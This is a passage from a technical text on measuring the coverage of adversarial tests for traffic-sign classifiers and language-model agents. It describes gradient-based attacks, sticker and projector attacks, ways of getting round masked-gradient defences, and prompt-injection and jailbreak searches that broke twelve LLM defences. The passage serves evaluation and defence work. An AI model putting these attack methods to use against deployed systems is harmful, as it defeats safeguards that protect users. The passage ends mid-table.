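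The savings grow with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives 13 tests that cover every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests. For *n* factors with *v* levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of any *t* factors grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*. Adding a factor therefore increases the number of tests much less than adding levels or raising *t*.

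### Removing impossible combinations

Test 6 projects light onto a sign in bright sun, which may be physically impossible. *SLAP* (2020) describes attacks on a real stop sign using a projector two metres away, which added about 800 lux to the sign's surface. The attacker can produce fewer colours as the surrounding light gets stronger. The experiments covered five levels of surrounding light, from 120 to 600 lux. A clear day at sunset is about 400 lux, and midday sun is tens of thousands.

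If the team rules out projected light in bright sun, it removes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 configurations, one for each combination of knowledge, goal and distance, and 198 remain. It also removes the pair "projected light, bright sun", which leaves 88 pairs. Test 6 can move to dusk, and the twelve tests still cover every remaining pair, because other tests include the other bright-sun pairs that test 6 covered.

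Each constraint shrinks the denominator, so a team can raise its coverage by declaring awkward combinations impossible. A team should exclude a combination only because the attack cannot exist within the threat model, not because testers expect it to fail. Here, whether the attack can exist depends on the attacker's equipment. *The Fluorescent Veil* gives a price range of $1,500 to $44,379 for the kind of projector used in such attacks. If the threat model allowed a far brighter light source, the team would have to restore the excluded pair.

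### What full pair coverage hides

Before the constraint is applied, the twelve tests cover 100% of pairs, 45% of triples (117 of 261) and 5.6% of whole configurations (12 of 216). If the classifier's only weakness is to stickers seen from 10 metres at dusk, the tests will miss it, because they include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides the factors. Suppose tests 1 to 3 used only black-and-white stickers, and the team then splits stickers into black-and-white blocks and coloured patterns. The new level adds 11 untested pairs, and coverage falls from 88/88 to 88/99, or 89%. Merging levels has the opposite effect. A team that covered every pair except those involving night would score 76/88, or 86%. If it merged dusk and night into "low light", the score would rise to 100% without another test.

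Published results show the same sensitivity to the level of detail. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, attacked language-model agents with prompt injection and counted the kinds of attack that worked at least once. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their broadest search succeeded in all 6 classes of attack (100%), 31 of 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of 132 sub-techniques (59%).

Some levels also inflate the count. Knowledge of the classifier makes no difference to a poster attack, so configurations that differ only in knowledge level describe the same physical test. With three knowledge levels, the 54 poster configurations contain only 18 different tests. A tidier model would give posters a single knowledge level, "not applicable".

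Two teams' coverage percentages are comparable only if they used the same coverage model. The list of untested items is usually more useful than the percentage, because a reader can check whether anything on it matters.

### Do attacks depend on only a few factors?

Testing pairs makes sense if most failures depend on one or two factors, and there is good evidence that they do in ordinary software. Starting in 1999, NIST researchers examined reports of real failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures by number of conditions, using data compiled by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei.

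| Factors needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Denial-of-service flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | 93 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column covers 3,045 publicly reported vulnerabilities, so the pattern holds for at least one kind of security flaw. But Kuhn and colleagues call the data inconclusive and warn that testing only pairs of factors may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. As of 2024, Kuhn knew of no failure that took more than six factors to trigger.

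NIST's *Autonomous Systems* page, updated in June 2026, applies this finding to self-driving cars and suggests that testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. Its example of a rare combination is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The page also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which 3-way testing of automated driving systems found every type of fault, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment. Yet it describes the assurance of autonomous systems that include neural networks as an unsolved problem. None of this evidence concerns an attacker who chooses the inputs.

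There is also reason to doubt that the six-factor rule transfers to machine learning. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that failures involve few factors because branches in code do. Of 7,685 branching expressions in avionics software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network has hardly any branches of that kind. The rule is false if the factors are pixels. The attack on the weighted-sum classifier combined 65,536 tiny pixel shifts, and no six of them would have worked alone.

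The rule could still hold for factors such as manipulation, distance and lighting, but no comparable tally appears to exist for attacks on models. The closest figure is for prompt injection, where Damianakis and Psounis report that the median attack template in curated collections combines three techniques. That figure counts every technique in a template, including any that may not have been needed. In their own experiments, short injections that mostly relied on one or two techniques broke 42.9% of the scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, so simple attacks often suffice against that model. It is unknown whether more complex combinations would break the remaining scenarios.

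Pair coverage of attacks is therefore a sensible way to spread a limited number of tests, but it lacks the evidence that supports it in ordinary software. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues point out in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) that, in general, a fault may need more than *t* factors to trigger it, so testers usually supplement covering arrays with other methods such as random sampling.

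### Coverage of machine-learning data

Researchers have found another use for combinatorial coverage in machine learning, which is to compare data sets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage. For a test set *T* and a training set *S*, it is the share of the combinations in *T* that never occur in *S*:

SDCC(*T*, *S*) = |*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|

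Kuhn illustrates the measure with two sets of satellite images that may contain aircraft, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set lost accuracy on the northern images, but a model trained on the smaller northern set lost none on the southern images. Differences in coverage may explain this, since 12% of the pairs of feature values in the northern images never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images.

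Cody and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits, rotated the test images by up to 90 degrees, and described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region in a map produced by a second network. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when every pair of their factor values had occurred in the upright images, and 18% when at least one pair was new.

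Cody and colleagues presented these results as a rebuttal of a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Li and colleagues had argued that the vast majority of possible combinations are adversarial and very few are natural, so testers learn little about ordinary use by covering the whole space. They had also found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues answered that their measure compares two sets of natural images rather than measuring coverage against all possible combinations. In their data, accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the rotation increased, while the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28%.

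The rebuttal only partly succeeds. Li and colleagues criticised coverage inside the network, whereas Cody and colleagues measured properties of the images. The correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map-region factor. The share of *rotated* pairs missing from the upright images seems the more direct sign of unfamiliar inputs, but it stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle from 15 to 90 degrees and did not vary with accuracy. Kuhn acknowledges that the link between these measures and accuracy needs much more work.

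Li's first objection matters much less for adversarial testing, because the tester wants unnatural inputs. The larger problem is that a small adversarial change would usually leave a digit's label, loop and amount of ink unchanged, and perhaps its map region too. The altered image would then count as covered even though the classifier gets it wrong. Factors that describe only the scene cannot show that an image was attacked, so the traffic-sign model includes the manipulation as a separate factor.

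### Weighting items by risk

Plain coverage treats a far-fetched attack and an easy one as equals. A team can instead give each item *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and report

weighted coverage = (sum of *w*ᵢ over tested items) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all items)

The test items can be weighted using the scores in the threat table. For a black-box attacker, multiplying feasibility by harm gives 8 and 5 for the two sticker attacks, 12 and 10 for projected light, 20 and 25 for posters, and 5 and 5 for the altered feed, for a total of 90. A team that tests everything except posters covers six of the eight items, or 75%, but only 50% by weight.

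If the team skips the altered feed instead, its weighted coverage is 89%, which looks high even though the tests omit a rare but far-reaching attack. The team should therefore report the plain figure as well as the weighted one.

The team can also use risk to decide how thoroughly to combine the factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a free NIST tool that applies a higher *t* to some factors than to others. The team might require every combination of manipulation, distance and lighting, because these determine what the camera records, and only pairs for the rest. With the bright-sun constraint, this requires at least 33 tests.

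### Testing a budget as a curve

Combinatorial testing needs a few discrete levels for each factor, so testers have to divide continuous quantities into bins. This works acceptably for distance but poorly for an attack budget. Suppose testers limit a sticker to 5% of the sign's area, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time. They cannot tell from that result whether a 6% sticker would succeed 12% of the time or 70%, and attackers do not have to stay within the testers' limit.

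Repeating the attack at several size limits and plotting the success rate against the limit is better than testing a single limit. The curve shows where the classifier starts to fail, and readers can apply whichever limit they find realistic. The curve also helps check the testers' work. An attacker allowed to cover 10% of the sign can still use a 5% sticker, so the best attack's success rate cannot fall as the limit rises. If the measured rate falls by more than chance would explain, the search at the larger limit was too weak.

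The number of attempts should be treated the same way. In *AutoPI*'s comparison, an attacker trained in advance broke 42.6% of the scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B on its first attempt and 87.4% within 100 attempts. Either figure alone would be a poor measure of the model's robustness. For continuous conditions, Tuncali and colleagues combine covering arrays, which set the discrete factors, with an automated search for the most dangerous values of the continuous ones.

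### Attempt coverage and success coverage

"Coverage" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. Attempt coverage is the share of items that testers have searched hard enough to count as tested, by a standard that the coverage model must state. High attempt coverage makes the evidence stronger. Success coverage is the share of items in which at least one attack worked, so a high value indicates a more vulnerable component.

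Recent work on language-model agents mostly reports success coverage. Damianakis and Psounis define coverage as the fraction of categories with at least one successful injection, and *ASPIRE* (2026), another automated attack system, measures it over confirmed vulnerabilities. This suits their purpose, which is to find varied attacks. (By contrast, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, count the pairs of attack properties that benchmarks contain, whether or not the attacks work.)

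Confusing the two measures can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. *AutoPI*'s full search works through all 132 sub-techniques on any scenario it has not yet broken. It succeeded with 78 of them against Qwen3.6-35B but only 10 against Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of what the testers tried against Haiku failed, but a reader who mistook the 10 for attempt coverage would think they had barely tested the model.

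Success coverage also differs from attack success rate. With an equal computing budget, the pre-trained attacker in the same comparison broke 84.1% of the scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, almost twice as many as *AutoPI*'s full search. But its successes used only 38 sub-techniques, and a developer who blocked those would still be exposed to attacks that use others.

Success coverage is harder to interpret when the items are pairs. Suppose that the attack succeeds in only one of the twelve tests, test 4, where a white-box attacker projects light from 10 metres at dusk to make the car misread the sign. Attempt coverage is 100% if the testers searched hard enough in every test. Test 4 contains ten of the 88 pairs, and all ten count as successes, so success coverage is 11%. Some of those pairs probably played no part in the success. For example, "white-box, dusk" also occurs in test 10, where the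 attack failed. To find out which levels matter, the testers have to repeat test 4 and change one factor at a time.

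## Searching each item hard enough to count as tested

Attempt coverage needs a rule for when testers have searched an item hard enough. For ordinary software the rule is easy, because a statement counts as covered once it has run. But an item such as "sticker, white-box, sign missed, 10 metres, bright sun" includes every sticker an attacker could print, and testers need to know whether any of them works. One sticker that fails is almost no evidence about the others.

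Trying stickers at random adds little. In the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, even the most damaging of a million random changes would lower the score for "stop" by only about 2% as much as the most damaging possible change of the same size. An attacker would calculate that change, so the tester has to do the same. An adversarial test is therefore an optimisation problem, and its result is unreliable if the optimisation is poor.

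An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might break images that this one did not (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., *RobustBench*, 2020). A certificate gives a lower bound. The exact figure is usually infeasible to compute.

### Following the gradient

A tester with white-box access can calculate the gradient, ∇*L*, which shows how fast the error measure *L*, known as the loss, would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular white-box attack on image classifiers, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

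*x*ₖ₊₁ = P(*x*ₖ + η · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

Here *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, *y* is the correct label and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by η. The projection P pulls back any pixel that goes beyond the limit ε. With a limit of 8 grey levels and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and then stays there unless the gradient changes direction.

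One full-sized step finds the best change for the weighted-sum classifier because its gradient is the same for every image. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, and the search can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but far from the best. Testers therefore use restarts, which are repeated runs of PGD from several random starting points.

PGD can still fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two of its usual settings, one of which is the fixed step size. In their experiments, PGD tended to level off at a poor solution whichever step size they chose, even with 1,000 steps, so a large number of steps is not evidence of a strong attack. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps. When fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, it halves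 the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

The other culprit is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient is

∇*L* = (*p*ᵧ − 1)∇*z*ᵧ + sum over wrong labels *i* of *p*ᵢ∇*z*ᵢ

where *z* is the model's raw score for a label, *p* is the probability it assigns to that label, and the subscript y marks the correct label. If the model is so confident that the computer rounds *p*ᵧ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, every term disappears and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000, which changes none of the model's decisions. One model that Croce and Hein tested got 81.3% of ordinary images right. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%, but with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores it reached 41.2%.

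### AutoAttack

Since no single attack works well on every model, Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps towards any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine targets and 100 steps for each.
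- Square Attack ignores the gradient and makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and keeping those that help.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Checking this takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, so a robust model takes more computation to test than a weak one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows four of these models, from teams led by Madry, Pang, Xiao and Chan. All four classify small photographs into ten categories, and the attacker may change each colour value by about 8 levels out of 255. The figures are percentages of images the model still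 classifies correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
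| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

A tester who used only the first attack on Pang's model would report 89.5% robust accuracy, when the true figure is zero. On Xiao's model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which doesn't use the model's weights, was the most effective.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it as the standard test but excludes three types of model on which standard attacks are unreliable: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The software also flags its own results when they look doubtful, and Croce and colleagues then try attacks designed for that model. The exclusions matter for a traffic-sign classifier because rounding the camera image to whole grey levels,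 an ordinary step, gives a gradient of zero.

### Query-only attacks

An attacker without the weights must work from the model's responses. Square Attack needs the score for each label, but other methods, such as Boundary Attack, need only the final label, which is all the black-box attacker in the threat table gets from the dashboard. Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a catalogue by the European standards body ETSI, lists seven techniques that need no knowledge of the model and twelve that need full knowledge.

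Testers usually have the model's weights and should use them even for black-box items, if only as a check. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a thorough white-box search that finds nothing is evidence for both items. But a successful white-box attack counts only for the white-box item until somebody reproduces it with queries alone or with a substitute model.

### Stickers that work from many viewpoints

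PGD optimises a change to one digital image, but a camera never sees a sticker in exactly the same way twice. Even within the item "10 metres, bright sun", the angle, the exact distance and the shadows all vary. Testers deal with this through expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many simulated views:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*t*₁(*s*), *y*) + … + *L*(*t*ₙ(*s*), *y*)]

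Here *s* is the sticker, and each *t*ᵢ renders the sign and sticker from a random viewpoint in random light. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so PGD needs no other change. At every step, the tester samples new views, calculates a gradient for each, and updates the sticker using their average.

The choice of average also matters. Wang and colleagues found with commercial cars that a sticker that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach. Suppose one sticker hides the sign 99% of the time in four segments of the approach but never in the fifth, and another hides it 70% of the time in all five. The first has the higher average, 79% against 70%, but it never hides the sign for the whole approach, while the second does so about 17% of the time if the segments are independent. Maximising the plain average would therefore select the first sticker. Averaging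 the logarithms of the success rates avoids this, because it ranks stickers by the product of their rates across the segments.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss like the plain average "inconsistent". They warn that an attack using such a loss can fail even when the optimiser finds the best possible value, so extra computing time does not help.

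### Gradient masking

Some models resist PGD only because their gradients are useless to it, and other methods still find adversarial inputs easily. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence can cause it and found a way round each.

A defence can make the gradient nonexistent or wrong. "Thermometer encoding" replaces a pixel brightness of 0.66 with the code 1111110000. The code stays the same for any brightness between 0.6 and 0.7 and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as normal but calculated the gradient as if the jumps were smooth ramps. The defence's reported accuracy was 50% under its inventors' own attack, and the new attack reduced it to 0% with the same limit on the change.

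The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial images created as it trains, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is worse than the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. In the original experiments, adversarial images made for a different model had already cut the accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack without access to the weights had beaten one with full access.

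Randomness in a defence can also make a search miss attacks that would succeed. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its inventors' strongest attack reduced accuracy only to 32.8%. They thought searching over more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

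Finally, a very long chain of calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode. This happened with a defence that used a second network to clean up each image, one small part at a time. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead of working back through the whole chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up.

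### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues broke those defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed after studying how each defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their inventors.

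They needed no new technical tools for this. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without considering how their own defence differed. Others had attacked a complicated defence with an even more complicated method, when one or two parts of the defence provided all the protection and a simple attack on those parts would have been stronger. Xiao's model in the table above was one of the thirteen. It passes on only the largest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch large parts of the network on or off, which makes the gradient useless for guiding an attack.

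Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was too strong even in 2020, when AutoAttack exposed several broken defences without any adjustment. But they were right that somebody has to study the defence, since RobustBench has to exclude the kinds of model that most need individual attention. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Adversarial training remains the main exception, but its protection does not carry over to other threat models, so a classifier that has learned to resist small pixel changes still needs a separate search for sticker attacks.

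### Twelve language-model defences

Researchers made the same mistakes when they began to defend language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observed that most tests of these defences either reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a generic search with little computing power. They retested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model do something its developer prohibits.

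In all of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, scores the model's response, and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts on each case. Another uses evolutionary search, in which a language model suggests changes to the best attempts so far. A third uses gradients, though they found these unreliable for text. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

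| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
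| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the check |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The MELON result also shows why the coverage model should include the attacker's knowledge as a factor, since an attacker who knew the design succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for one who did not.

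The team used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so these rates cannot be used to rank the defences. The team also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. The results therefore do not show how a defence would fare against a casual attacker with ten attempts. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. For a coverage claim, running a fixed list of old attacks should not be enough to count an item as tested.

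### The rule for crediting an item

An item with a confirmed success needs no further search to count as tested, although the success rate may still be too low. Strict checks are necessary when the attack fails or rarely works. A reasonable rule is to credit such an item only if it meets all of these conditions:

- More steps and more restarts do not raise the success rate by more than chance would explain.
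- With an unlimited budget, the attack succeeds in every case. A sticker that may cover the whole sign must be able to hide it, so a search that cannot manage even this has a fault.
- Attacks with full access do at least as well as query-only attacks on the same cases.
- Random sampling finds no successes that the optimised search missed.
- At least one attack takes account of the final version of the component and its defences.

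The conditions on unlimited budgets, query-only attacks and random sampling come from Athalye and colleagues' list of warning signs of gradient masking. The list also includes one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and success rates that do not rise with the size of the permitted change. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that other researchers had begun to treat passing the list as sufficient proof that gradients are not masked, and that some masked gradients pass it. Failing a condition is therefore a good reason to withhold credit, but meeting them all shows only that the search has no obvious fault.

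Suppose, for example, that test 1 in the covering array is a white-box sticker attack that hides a stop sign from 10 metres in bright sun, and testers have 200 photographs of the sign for it. PGD with 100 steps hides the sign in 22 photographs (11%). With 1,000 steps and ten restarts, it hides the sign in 24 (12%), so the search seems to have converged. But a query-only attack hides the sign in 58. The testers find that the software that crops the image also rounds its pixel values, which blocks the gradient. Once they approximate the gradient through the rounding, PGD succeeds on 118 photographs (59%), including all 58. If they had only increased the steps and restarts, they would have reported 12%.

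Test 1 does not count towards coverage until the testers fix the search. Six of its ten pairs, such as "sticker, 10 metres", appear in no other test in the array. Attempt coverage is therefore 82 pairs out of 88, or 93%, although the team has run all twelve tests.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a sticker that covers the whole sign, so testers can instead run the same search on the model with its defences switched off. If the search fails there too, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

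### Measuring the search itself

The checks give a yes or no, but testers can also measure how good a search is. One way is to take whichever attack did best on each image, as AutoAttack does, and compare the combined robust accuracy with that of the best single attack. The combined figure was only 0.2 points lower on Madry's model, but 1.9 points lower on Xiao's. A large drop suggests that adding more attacks would lower accuracy further. A small drop is weaker evidence that it wouldn't, since all the attacks may miss the same adversarial examples.

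A more direct method is to test the search on known weaknesses and count how many it finds. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues allows such a count. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together broke 100% and the automated search broke 69%, so the search missed almost a third of the scenarios known to be breakable. This is not a fair comparison, because hundreds of people had many chances at each scenario, but it still shows what the search misses.

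Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted known oddities in a model by training it on canaries, which are images with deliberately wrong labels. They used a first model to pick images that seemed easy to push to another label, gave each image that label, and trained a new model on the altered data. Then they checked which wrong labels the new model had learned, and used PGD to search for a small change to the image that would make the model give the correct label.

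The main example used adversarial training, with 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) turned into canaries. The model learned the wrong label for 337 of them (67.40%). With changes limited to 8 levels per colour value, PGD restored the correct label for 307 of those 337 (91.10%). The ordinary attack success rate for the same model was only 36.82%.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the ordinary test missed most of the model's weaknesses. The attack pushed 36.82% of correctly classified ordinary images to a chosen wrong label, and it pushed 91.10% of learned canaries back to the right one. Jung and Szyller chose the canaries because they were fragile, and a wrong label that the model learned as an exception probably holds only in a small region around the image. They also used the same attack in both tests, so the gap cannot show that one search was stronger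 than the other.

The audit is therefore better at revealing a model's weak spots than at measuring the search. It does show how much an average can hide, since half the permitted change was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries. But when PGD failed to restore one of the remaining 30 canaries, the audit could not show whether the search was too weak or no suitable change existed. The audit also requires a retrained model, which classified 81% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84% for the version without canaries. To measure a search, testers need planted weaknesses that they have already shown to be exploitable within the budget.

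### Errors in scoring

A search also needs a reliable way to recognise success. For an image classifier this is simple, because the label is either right or wrong. For a language model, testers often use a judge, usually another model or a set of rules, to decide whether a reply is harmful. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, show how badly this can go when real successes are rare. If π is the share of attacks that really succeed, *d* the share of real successes that the judge detects and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

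share of flagged replies that are real successes = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

They give 90% for *d* and 30% for *f* as typical of the simple pattern-matching judges that come with many testing tools. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed. The judge flags 90 of the 100 real successes, along with 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of the 3,060 flagged replies, about 3%, are real successes. The testers would report an attack success rate of 31% when the true rate is 1%.

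Passing the flagged replies to a second judge helps a lot. If that judge detects 85% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, the share of correct flags in this example rises to about 20%. This works only if the judges make independent mistakes, so Noumi and colleagues warn against using the same model twice with different prompts. The second judge also misses some real successes, so the two together catch only 77 of the 100. For an item that seems to have resisted every attack, a missed success is worse than a false flag, so people should read a sample of the replies that the judges passed as harmless.

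Optimisation makes judging errors more serious, because a search for attacks that maximise the judge's score may find ones that fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Some replies cannot be scored, for example because the provider blocked them or they broke off halfway. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record these as failed attacks. They expect successful attacks to be over-represented among such replies, since a provider is more likely to block a harmful one. Recording them as failures would then make the model look safer than it is. It is better to count unscored replies separately. If none of 960 scored attacks succeeded and another 40 had no score, the success rate among the 1,000 is between 0% and 4%.

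### When success rates are comparable

Testers often compare success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons are invalid. A valid comparison requires that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and are measured accurately enough to support the conclusion.

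One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one against the same model. But the new method chose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

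Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because it may make different mistakes on different models. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *d*α + *f*(1 − α)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models and still produce different measured attack success rates, even if attackers break both models exactly half the time. If the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies on one model, the measured rate is 46%. If it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other, the measured rate is 60%.

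The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, in the earlier study's category for prohibited political activities, complying with only one of ten requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate in that category is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

Testers using a coverage model should therefore report each item's success rate with the number of attempts per case and the judge's error rates. They should also keep every attempt, reply and verdict, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards from summary figures.

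## Neuron coverage and other measures taken inside the model

The coverage model built so far starts from a list of attacks, which may be incomplete. A rival approach avoids the list by measuring how much of the network's internal activity the tests exercise. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore*. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons, so they proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code.

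### Counting active neurons

A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. If *N* is the set of neurons and *T* the set of tests, then

neuron coverage = |{*n* in *N* : output of *n* for *x* > *t*, for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the same texts through the language model Llama 2 and measured 97% coverage with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75.

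Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected that one threshold cannot suit every neuron, because some neurons normally produce much larger outputs than others. They first recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. Multi-section coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a neuron outside its range:

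multi-section coverage = (sections reached, over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |*N*|)

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the neurons whose output went above their range, and divides that count by |*N*|. Another, top-*k* neuron coverage, counts the neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer.

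An invented classifier with a layer of four neurons, *a* to *d*, shows how the measures work. Each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training. A neuron in the next layer receives 2*a* − *c*, and the classifier answers "stop" if this number is positive. The example uses four images, all of a stop sign.

| Image | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | 2*a* − *c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Stop |
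| Dusk | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | Stop |
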